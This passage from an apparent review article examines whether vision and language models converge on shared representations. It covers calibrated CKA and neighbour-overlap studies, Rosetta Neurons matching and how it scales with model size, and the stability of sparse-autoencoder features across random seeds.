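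Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 17 vision transformers and 12 language models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the best-layer score with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for neighbour overlap.

They therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near which. They also tried a form of CKA that responds only to very small distances. After calibration, this measure showed no agreement for most pairs of models, so the models seem to agree on which images are neighbours but not on how close they are.

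The revision concerns the trend with capability, which is weaker but still present, with a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the models do share some global structure.

### Which images are related, and how far apart they are

CKA covers all pairs of images and depends on numerical distances, whereas neighbour overlap covers only near neighbours and ignores the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison can't show which of these two differences matters.

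To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all n images into one network. Each model's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. If the images form two distant clusters, every image's ten nearest neighbours may lie in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters.

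On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap was always above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. It ranked the pairs in almost the same order as neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968).

They then weighted each shared link by exp(−|log D_A − log D_B|/τ), where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets the tolerance for differences in length. The weight falls as the two lengths diverge. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps 39% of its weight. At that setting, calibrated agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for trees.

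Some of that fall is automatic, because a stricter tolerance shrinks every weight. The weaker trend with model size is better evidence. As the tolerance tightened from 1 to 0.0001, the average rank correlation between language-model size and agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for neighbours and from 0.65 to 0.13 for trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which images are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

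The global half of this conclusion has less support than it appears to, because a minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, as Shi and colleagues point out. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate groups of images, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches become more common as models grow.

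Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' calibration shows that global convergence is absent. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers with many effective dimensions, and the threshold for a best-layer score follows the highest chance level among the layers. If that level rises faster with model size than the observed score does, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of the best-scoring one, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

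Neighbour overlap, which measures local similarity, also depends on such choices and on sample size. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family, its correlation with model size was 0.84 under the original procedure, which clips extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, it was −0.92. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to one million and found that, with a small fixed k, the trend with capability became much weaker. Whether models converge globally is still an open question.

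### Scores between vision models

Both retests pair a vision model with a language model, so they don't show whether a classifier and a masked autoencoder represent images alike. Vision-language scores also depend on the captions. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats a caption as an incomplete measurement of a scene, since each writer leaves some things out. Correcting for these omissions changed the ranking of language models. A small sentence encoder had higher raw scores than every language model with 7 billion parameters, but after the correction it scored below a whole family of models on video clips.

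Herbst and colleagues found a similar dependence on captions. Language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to overlap more with DINOv3, with a correlation of 0.46 for the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Comparing two vision models removes this source of error because both receive exactly the same image.

Two vision models are also much more similar to each other than a vision model is to a language model. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images with k = 10, Herbst and colleagues report a peak overlap of 0.538 between two vision models, against 0.143 between DINOv3 and a language model. These are raw scores, but calibration would change them little. Even with a threshold of 0.02, twice the chance level, they would be about 0.53 and 0.13. However, the study's image-only models were DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE. None learned from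 class labels or captions, and the first two are successive versions of the same method.

In one check, Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA between DINOv2 models of different widths, and did the same within a family of supervised ViTs. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88), so width inflates CKA in trained networks as well as in random noise. But the models within each family share a training objective, so comparing them can't show whether different objectives lead to similar representations.

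These comparisons leave out most combinations of objectives. A fuller test would calibrate the best-layer scores for classifiers, caption-trained models, self-supervised models and generators on the same images, but nobody seems to have done this yet. It would take little computing time. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles for neighbour overlap take 52 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. At that speed, comparing all 2,016 pairs of 64 models with 12 layers each would take about four hours, plus the time needed to record the activations.

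### Equal scores for different concepts

Even a perfectly calibrated score cannot identify which concepts two models share. Take three models that each represent two uncorrelated features of equal variance:

| Model | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | Colour | Shape |
| B | Shape | Texture |
| C | Texture | Colour |

With enough images, CKA is 0.5 for every pair of models, but each pair shares a different feature: A and B share shape, B and C share texture, and A and C share colour. A table of pairwise scores would make it look as if all three models shared some of the same features, although no feature is common to all three.

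Looking at the neighbours that two models agree on shows which images both models treat as similar, but not why. Two photographs of red sports cars might be neighbours in one model because of their colour and in the other because of their shape. To find out, researchers have to compare individual features.

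## Matching single neurons between models

The most direct way to compare features is to take each neuron in one model and look for a neuron in the other that responds to the same parts of the same images. Li and colleagues had tried a version of this on copies of one classifier. *Rosetta Neurons* applied it to eight models with very different objectives. Five are encoders, which take an image as input: a ResNet-50 classifier, a CLIP ResNet-50, an MAE, and two DINO models (a ResNet-50 and a ViT). The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are GANs, which turn random numbers into images.

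In the ViTs, the method compares neurons from a small network inside each layer, rather than the 768 numbers the layer outputs for each patch. This network expands 768 numbers per patch to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and compresses the result back to 768. The method uses the 3,072 values just after the nonlinear function, where the team found that neurons have distinct activation maps. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating these axes would change what the network computes, so individual neurons here are less arbitrary than the axes of the layer's output. A ViT-Base has 12 layers, which gives 36,864 of these neurons.

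### The matching procedure

1. Generate a set of images with a GAN and record the activation map of every neuron in every layer. Then run the same images through an encoder and record its maps too.
2. For each pair of neurons, one from each model, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger by bilinear interpolation.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation r between the two neurons over all images i and positions x:

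 r(u, v) = Σ (uᵢₓ − ū)(vᵢₓ − v̄) / √(Σ (uᵢₓ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢₓ − v̄)²)

4. For each neuron, list the K neurons in the other model that correlate with it most strongly. Keep a pair only if each neuron is on the other's list. Such pairs are called mutual nearest neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with the same GAN and each of the other encoders. If a GAN neuron has a match in every encoder, join those matches into one set.
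6. Match the GAN with itself in the same way, and merge sets whose GAN neurons are mutual neighbours. This groups duplicates, such as several neurons that all respond to edges.

Subtracting the means and dividing by the spread removes differences in scale, so a neuron that outputs values around 100 can match one that outputs values around 0.1. Because the correlation includes positions, two neurons must respond in the same places as well as to the same images to match. The search covers every layer because matching neurons can be at different depths. In one example from *Rosetta Neurons*, they are in layer 8 of one transformer and layer 11 of the other.

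With 1,600 generated images and K = 5, about 50 concepts typically emerged per dataset. The team identified them afterwards by looking at images, without a predefined vocabulary. For ImageNet, they compiled dictionaries for single classes. The one for tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, includes the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone, which a list of object names would have missed.

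Using one class at a time keeps the GAN's class input from creating false matches. But a dictionary built only from pictures of tench can't show whether its "hand" neurons respond to hands in other pictures.

Joining the matches through a GAN also means that the method will miss a concept all five encoders share if no single GAN neuron represents it. And the method never checks that the encoders' neurons match one another. Two neurons that each correlate at 0.8 with the same GAN neuron could correlate with each other at as little as 0.28.

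The matches could also come from shared training data. Four of the five encoders and two of the three GANs were trained on ImageNet. CLIP is the only encoder that wasn't, so its matches are the study's best evidence that the concepts don't depend on one dataset.

### Using the matches to reconstruct photographs

The team also tested whether the matches can carry information from an encoder to a GAN. They used inversion, the search for random numbers from which a GAN will produce a given photograph. The usual search adjusts the numbers until the generated image is close to the photograph under a perceptual loss, which compares the two images' features in another network. Guided inversion also runs the photograph through the encoder and adjusts the numbers to make each matched GAN neuron's map correlate with its partner's map in the encoder.

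The team ran this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL. They measured accuracy with PSNR, which is based on squared pixel error, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance.

| Matches used as guidance | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.99 | 0.48 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 15.06 | 0.45 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 15.20 | 0.44 |
| All five encoders | 15.42 | 0.46 |

A rise in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 means the typical pixel error falls from about 20% of the brightness range to about 17%. That is a modest gain on a poor reconstruction, but the matches do seem to transfer something. The team suspects it is mostly layout, since the extra goal acts directly on the GAN's early layers. The experiment didn't include a search guided by randomly paired neurons, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on correct pairing. It also tests the matches as a group, so a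 few good ones could account for the whole improvement.

Inversion is perhaps more useful for finding out what a single matched pair of neurons responds to. The team repeated the search for one pair from several random starting points, which produced varied images that all activate the pair in the same places. One pair had seemed to respond to hats, but the images showed that it responded to the colour red.

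In other experiments, the team lowered the maps of one or two GAN neurons and searched for an input to the GAN that would produce the altered maps. This removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate in the generated images. Changing the input may also have changed many other neurons, so the edits don't isolate the effect of the matched neurons.

Some matches were misleading. One pair of matched neurons, from StyleGAN-XL and the DINO ResNet-50, seemed to detect a dog's tongue, but in a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, both responded where the tongue would normally be. The team describes this as a risk of spurious correlation. However, both neurons may be detecting the area below a dog's nose, in which case the match is valid and only the "tongue" label is wrong.

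### Why a mutual match can be weak

Mutual matching depends on the ranking of correlations and ignores their size. Suppose models A and B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With K = 1, the method keeps A1 and B1 because they are each other's best match. A2 also correlates most strongly with B1, at 0.79 (62% shared variance), but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so the method discards the pair and A2 has no match. It keeps A3 and B3 because they are each other's best match, even though their correlation is only 0.22 (5% shared variance).

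Raising K to 2 recovers the match of A2 with B1, but it also adds A1 with B2 (0.40) and A2 with B2 (0.35), and it keeps A3 with B3. Changing K alone can't solve the problem, so the method also needs a minimum correlation.

Mutual best matching also needs a null baseline, because it finds at least one match even if the two models have nothing in common. The highest number in the table is always the highest in its row and its column. If all the entries in a table comparing N neurons from each model were independent random numbers, each would have a 1 in 2N − 1 chance of being highest in both its row and its column. The expected number of matches would then be N²/(2N − 1), which is 1.8 for a three-by-three table and about half of each model's neurons for a large one.

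*Rosetta Neurons* gives neither a minimum correlation nor a null baseline, in the main text or the appendix. It justifies the mutual rule by arguing that neurons are most likely to be each other's nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution, so the rule should discard noisy pairs. This is a reason to expect fewer false matches, but not an estimate of how many remain among the 50 or so concepts. Requiring a match in all five encoders probably removes many of the false matches.

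The size of accidental correlations depends on the number of images. If a neuron's responses to 1,600 images were independent and normally distributed, its best accidental correlation among 36,864 candidates would be about 0.10. A correlation of 0.22 would then be unlikely to arise by chance, though it could still reflect a general property such as brightness. Accidental correlations can be much higher for neurons that respond to only a few images, so it is safer to measure them by shuffling the order of the images for one model and repeating the whole search.

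### How the number of matches grows with model size

Dravid and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the earlier study, later added such controls and counted the matches in much larger models. They tested encoders from three families: OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained mainly by self-distillation; and Pixio, which consists of masked autoencoders. They paired each encoder with a diffusion model of similar size. The vision models range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. They used K = 1 and the 50,000 class-balanced generated images mentioned earlier.

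The original method had failed on diffusion models. The 2023 explanation was that these models build an image over many steps, and the partly finished image they receive at each step affects the result more than any single neuron does. The new study may have succeeded because it used diffusion models that generate an image in a single step.

In every combination of families, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, larger models have more matches, but a smaller share of their neurons match. For example, with an exponent of 0.6, a 15-fold increase from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons multiplies the number of matches by 15^0.6, or about 5, so the matched share falls to about a third of what it was.

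Dravid and colleagues plot the counts for vision models without listing them, but they give some figures for language models, which follow the same pattern. A language model with 3,072 neurons had 517 matches, or 17% of its neurons, and one with 98,304 had 5,178, or 5%. The number of matches grew tenfold while the number of neurons grew 32-fold, an exponent of about 0.66. In a separate comparison between Pythia-160M and GPT-2, 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 neurons had a match, or 7%, so most neurons have no match even in fairly small models.

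The team also looked for neurons in one model that had matches in two others. For instance, some neurons in the diffusion models matched both an OpenCLIP neuron and a Pixio neuron. These three-way matches were rarer, but their number grew in a similar way. They are the study's most relevant result for comparing objectives, because they span models trained to generate images, match images with captions and fill in hidden patches.

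The team ran two controls to test whether the method could produce this growth by itself. In untrained networks with random weights, they found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled the activations of one trained model, so that its neurons kept the same values but no longer lined up with the other model's image patches. The number of matches fell to between about 20 and 100, again with no consistent trend.

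That is far below the half of all neurons expected for a table of independent random numbers, probably because accidental correlations between real neurons aren't independent. A few neurons with rare, very strong activations may have the highest accidental correlation with almost every neuron in the other model, but with K = 1 each of these few can have only one match. The shuffle therefore gives a better baseline than the theoretical figure.

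The shuffle leaves two kinds of false match undetected:

- It moved individual patches, which also destroys any agreement about position. Two neurons that merely respond to the same part of the picture would therefore still count as a shared feature, unless one swaps whole images and keeps the patches in place.
- It estimates how many matches appear when the models have nothing in common. Real models have at least broad properties in common, such as a response to brightness, and those can produce weak mutual pairs like A3 and B3. The study keeps every mutual pair, whatever its correlation.

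The choice of images had a fairly small effect on the matches. The team tested this by matching an OpenCLIP model directly with a DINOv2 model, first on real photographs and then on generated images. The generated images gave 93% as many matches, and about 86 of every 100 matches found on photographs were also found on generated images (an intersection over union of about 0.8). This check involved no neurons from a generator, so it doesn't rule out false matches that come from a generator's class input.

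The number of images mattered more. In a test with one diffusion model and one OpenCLIP model, the set of matches became stable only at around 50,000 images. Some matches in a dictionary based on 1,600 images might therefore change with more generated images, although images of a single class vary less.

The growth law is based on few models. The fits are very close, with R² values around 0.99, but the DINOv2 curve has only three sizes and the other two have five, and it is easy to fit a straight line through three points. The diffusion curve also mixes model families. Its three smallest models are from pMF and its two largest are from Sana and Flux, so they differ in more than size. The language-model results, which extend to about 30 billion parameters, make the general pattern more convincing than the vision results would alone.

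DINOv3 models were an exception, as their number of matches with diffusion models did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training includes a constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are spread over neurons.

### Why most neurons have no match

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with superposition. In their account, each of a network's most useful features has a neuron almost to itself, while the other features share neurons. The same features are most useful to two networks trained on similar data, so the neurons for those features match. The shared neurons differ because there are many equally good ways to mix features.

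The mathematical version ranks features from most to least useful and assumes that the usefulness of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The network then chooses the scores to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

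where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The limit reflects the fact that N neurons have only so much variance to divide among the features.

At the best allocation, slightly more isolation would bring the same benefit for every feature that already has some. This gives sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the others. The cutoff and the number of features clean enough to match both grow in proportion to N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.67.

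If a feature has isolation s in both models, its best neurons in the two models will correlate at s/(1 + s). The effect of size is easiest to see with β = 2, where four times as many neurons double the cutoff:

| Feature's rank | Correlation, cutoff at 100 | Correlation, cutoff at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The feature at rank 100 has no matching neuron in the smaller models but has a good one in the larger models. Features that already had a match become cleaner, which fits the team's finding that matched neurons are easier to interpret in larger models. The number of matches doubles while the number of neurons quadruples, so the share of neurons with a match halves.

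This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has measured β separately, and some value of β will fit any exponent between 0 and 1. In simulations, mutual matching recovered the predicted exponents, but the team had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching method would detect such a pattern, but not that trained networks allocate their neurons this way.

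Duplicates could also contribute to the falling share. If larger models have more near-copies of the same neuron, more neurons will go unmatched because a copy matches slightly better, as happened with A2. Raising K, which lets duplicates match, produced more pairs, but the exponent stayed below 1, so duplicates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What a missing match means

A match for 7% of neurons doesn't mean that two models share 7% of their concepts. A2 has no match even though it correlates with B1 at 0.79, because K = 1 allows each neuron only one partner. A concept can also be spread over many neurons in one or both models. In the superposition account, a feature beyond the cutoff has an isolation score of 0, but Dravid and colleagues say this means "negligible single-neuron isolation, not the absence of being represented". Another part of the network could still recover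 the feature from a weighted sum of neurons.

DINOv3's match counts don't rise steadily with model size as DINOv2's do. This is more likely because a change in training altered how concepts are divided among neurons than because the larger DINOv3 models lack visual concepts that the larger DINOv2 models have. A difference in match counts between two training objectives could have the same cause.

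Such a difference is also hard to interpret without knowing how many neurons would match if the objective stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that some neurons had no close counterpart even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. No two vision models compared in the two Rosetta studies differ only in their starting weights, so the studies' counts can't separate the effect of the objective from variation between training runs.

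Single-neuron matching is therefore much better at finding shared features than at ruling them out. A strong match that exceeds a good null baseline shows that two models respond to the same thing in the same places, and the three-way matches show that this can happen between models trained with very different objectives. Researchers have to separate the concepts that neurons mix together, for example with sparse autoencoders, before they can look for those concepts.

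## Matching features found separately in each model

Researchers break each model's activations into features separately, then look for features in different models that respond to the same images. The first step is partly random, so two runs on the same model can produce different features, and a comparison between models has to allow for that.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of one layer. It converts an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z and then rebuilds x from that list:

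z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction among the model's neurons that represents one feature, and the corresponding number in z is that feature's activation. *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) used eight entries per neuron, or 8,192 features for a layer of 1,024 neurons.

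A dictionary that large can rebuild the activations in many ways, so the SAE also needs a sparsity rule to limit how many entries it uses at once. One rule adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of z. The TopK rule keeps the k largest numbers in z (32 in Cornet and colleagues' study) and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more entries than others. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) used BatchTopK to follow features through training.

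The fur-and-wheels example shows why sparsity helps. Describing the dog, the car, the dog in a car and the empty sky takes five non-zero numbers with model B's mixed neurons, but only four with separate directions for fur and wheels, so a sparsity rule favours the separate directions. But if images of dogs in cars outnumbered images of dogs alone and cars alone combined, the mixed axes would be sparser. A larger dictionary might also give "dog in a car" its own entry. SAE features therefore depend on the training images and the dictionary size as well as on the model.

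### Non-negative factorisation

An older method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Let A be a table with a row for each image patch and a column for each neuron. NMF approximates A as the product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a concept, written as a pattern over neurons, and U gives the strength of each concept in each patch. Neither U nor W may contain negative numbers, so concepts can't cancel each other out. ViT activations are often negative, so researchers analyse ViTs with semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in W only.

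*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats NMF and SAEs as the same problem under different constraints. Both minimise the error in rebuilding A from a dictionary, but an SAE must compute the strength of each entry with a small network and use only a few entries at a time. SAEs rebuild activations more accurately. On DINOv2, with 2,000 entries, a TopK SAE captured 89.5% of the variance, compared with 67.4% for semi-NMF.

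### Three matching rules

Researchers can't directly compare dictionary directions from two models, because each direction is defined over its own model's neurons. They compare the features' activations on the same images instead, usually by one of three rules:

- Best correlation gives each feature the highest correlation it has with any feature in the other model. Several features can share a partner.
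- One-to-one assignment gives every feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.
- Regression predicts a feature as a weighted sum of all the other model's features or neurons. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations on new images.

Suppose model A has one "dog" feature, which outputs 1 on every patch that shows part of a dog. Model B has separate features for dogs' heads, bodies and legs, each active on a different 1% of patches. Neither model has any other dog features.

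| Rule | A's "dog" | B's "head", "body" and "legs" |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation | 0.57 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 |
| One-to-one assignment | 0.57 | 0.57 for one, about 0 for the others |
| Regression on all features | 1.00 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.5, best correlation counts three of B's features as shared, which is too many because A doesn't distinguish heads from legs. With a threshold of 0.7, it counts none, although B's features are enough to recognise a dog. One-to-one assignment counts only one of the three narrow features as shared and pairs the other two with unrelated features.

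One-to-one assignment can also separate the best-matched pair. In the earlier table of neuron correlations, A1 and B1 correlate at 0.82, but pairing A1 with B2 (0.40) and A2 with B1 (0.79) gives the highest total correlation.

Regression handles the split correctly, because A's "dog" feature is the sum of B's three narrow features. Regression in the other direction fails, which shows that A's features can't express B's narrower concepts. However, regression can overcount shared concepts by assembling ones that a model never represents as a unit. For example, it would predict a "dog or car" feature perfectly from separate features for dogs and cars.

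Regression also needs to be scored on new images, because it can fit noise. With 768 neurons as predictors and 3,200 patches, a regression on pure noise would explain about 24% of the variance in the patches used to fit it, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.

### Shared and unique concepts in pairs of models

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents RSVC, a method built around regression. It gives a similar example, in which one model has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and the other has a separate concept for each. In the paper's experiments, regression usually gave higher scores than best correlation.

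RSVC works on one class at a time:

1. Take the images that either model assigns to the class, and cut each into 16 patches.
2. Factorise each model's activations on these patches into 10 concepts, using NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for ViTs.
3. Predict each concept's strengths in one model from the other model's neurons. The regression (a lasso) penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it relies on few neurons.
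4. Correlate the predicted and actual strengths on new images.

The team first tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18s on bird photographs with pink squares added. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it helped identify the species. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species. The second network's neurons predicted the first network's pink-square concept with a correlation of about 0, but they predicted two other eider concepts well.

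The team then compared a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with a small ViT, a small ViT with a large one, and DINO with MAE. Most concepts scored above 0.6. A few scored low even though they contributed strongly to one model's decisions. For example, the ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, but the small ViT's prediction of it responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

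To test whether such differences affect behaviour, the team replaced one concept's strengths with values predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations and ran the classifier's last layer on them. As a control, they did the same with values predicted from the model's own neurons. The output changed more when the other model predicted the concept poorly, but only for important concepts.

A concept that is missing from one model can be important in the model that has it. Its absence doesn't fully explain why the two models behave differently, because the model without it may reach the same answer in another way. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference between models to the many concepts of moderate similarity and importance, and only some of it to concepts unique to one model.

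DINO and MAE are the most relevant pair for comparing objectives, and the only pair with no concepts that were both important and poorly predicted. Their average similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different random seeds. But the team had fine-tuned all these models to name bird species, which probably made them more alike. RSVC also has the limits of any class-by-class comparison.

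### What image encoders trained with text have in common

Cornet and colleagues' comparison did not need class labels. They trained TopK SAEs on 21 encoders: the image and text halves of CLIP, DFN and SigLIP2 (trained to match images with captions), three kinds of image-only model, and the language models BERT and DeBERTa. The image models processed up to 118,287 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the language models processed the captions.

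Their score, weighted maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (wMPPC), averages the best correlations ρᵢ of a model's features:

wMPPC = Σ Sᵢρᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

The weight Sᵢ is the sum of feature i's activations over all images, so strong and frequent features count for more. The score depends on direction. The large CLIP image encoder, as the source, scored as follows:

| Compared with | Training | Last layers | All layers |
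|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | Images and captions | 0.278 | 0.446 |
| DFN | Images and captions | 0.265 | 0.489 |
| ViT | Class names | 0.232 | 0.444 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| BERT | Text only | 0.203 | 0.194 |

In the last layer, CLIP's features match those of other caption-trained encoders best, and they match DINOv2's features barely better than they match BERT's. When features from all layers are compared, DINOv2 matches CLIP as well as the caption-trained models do. Training on captions therefore seems to affect features mostly near the output. Scores are higher when all layers are included, partly because each feature then has 24 times as many candidates to match.

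The team also looked for individual CLIP features that only some models share. For a group of models G that should have the feature and a group H that should not, comparative sharedness is

Δᵢ = Sᵢ × [(lowest ρᵢ in G)² − (highest ρᵢ in H)²].

A feature whose best correlations are 0.6 and 0.5 in G and at most 0.3 in H scores 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16, multiplied by its weight. G contained SigLIP2, DFN and a second SAE trained on CLIP with another seed. The second SAE filters out features that CLIP's SAEs don't find reliably. H contained DINOv2, an ImageNet-trained ViT and MambaVision, a classifier.

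The top 1%, or 81 features, tended to group images that look different but are related in some other way. One responded to elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another to several Italian dishes. Others responded to trains of every type, or to pets doing unusual things such as wearing ties. Another responded to horses, skis, surfboards and bicycles, all of which people ride.

When Cornet and colleagues put BERT and DeBERTa in group G instead, they found similar kinds of features, and 16 of the 81 top features were the same, whereas two random selections would share about one. But both rankings use the same weights and the same group H, so some overlap would occur even if the language models contributed nothing.

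These results suggest that training on captions leads image encoders to group things the way language does. They don't prove it, because the caption-trained models were also trained on different and often far more pictures. The team named the features by looking at the images that activated them most, which can make a feature seem more coherent than it is.

### Matching groups of patches

Correlation and regression represent a concept as a single number that varies. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) represent it as a cloud of similar activation vectors, which may be curved. They compress the vectors to at most 50 dimensions and run a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions. Each vector then gets a degree of membership in every cluster.

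The comparison between two models is based on whether both place each pair of vectors about equally close together. If each vector belongs to exactly one cluster, the score is the Rand index, which is the fraction of pairs that are in the same cluster in both models or in different clusters in both. A version for single concepts compares one cluster from each model.

This score handles the dog example, but may be too lenient. If the models disagreed only about pairs of dog patches that show different parts, which are 0.06% of all pairs, the score would be 0.9994. Unrelated models would also score highly. Two models that each divided the patches at random into 100 equal clusters would agree on about 98% of pairs, because most pairs are in different clusters. The score therefore needs a shuffled baseline even more than a correlation does.

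The study compared four ViTs of the same size: a classifier, CLIP, DINO and MAE. Its main finding is that models trained with more supervision organised their representations less clearly into semantic groups. This pattern is tentative because the study covers only four models, and CLIP differs from the others in its training images as well as its objective. The other three were all trained on ImageNet, so differences among them are easier to attribute to the objective.

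### Another seed gives another dictionary

All these methods compare extracted features, and an SAE doesn't always extract the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model and the same text, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the directions in E and once by those in D. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

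In a small model, Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared between runs. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had appeared in none of the others. Many of these were clearly interpretable, so an interpretable feature may still not reappear in another run. Larger dictionaries and more active entries made the overlap smaller, and longer training made it larger.

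Vision models have the same problem. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of four settings and counted the matches for which both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7:

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Strong matches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% |
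| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% |

Halving the dictionary raised the share from 51% to 79%. The layer 6 SAEs, which had the fewest strong matches, also used the most entries per patch, about 552. Each SAE learned from only 4,000 images, so more data might improve these figures.

The missing features might be present in the other SAE but split into several. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Unstable features tended to lie in groups of directions that reappeared, although the individual directions within a group changed. But when Li tried to rebuild weakly matched features from all the features of the other SAE, almost none of the replacements had the same effect on the model's output. The two SAEs may cover the same directions but activate their features on different patches.

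### Can SAEs be made more stable?

Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between dictionary entries matched one-to-one. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and SAEs with a sum penalty 0.71, while two forms of NMF scored about 0.93. To improve stability, they proposed the archetypal SAE, which requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. A relaxed version lets entries lie close to such an average. In practice, they average 32,000 cluster centres rather than individual activations. The relaxed version scored 0.93 and rebuilt the activations about as well as a TopK SAE.

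Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability comes from the starting point. Every archetypal run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs are identical before training starts. Using the original team's example code, which analyses DINOv2's patches from pictures of rabbits, they measured the average distance between matched entries (1 minus cosine similarity):

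| SAE | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the constraint seems to make the runs diverge. In a further test on a language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts did converge, but only to a distance of about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The vision test covers only one class of image and one group of settings, but it's hard to see how the original comparison could separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start.

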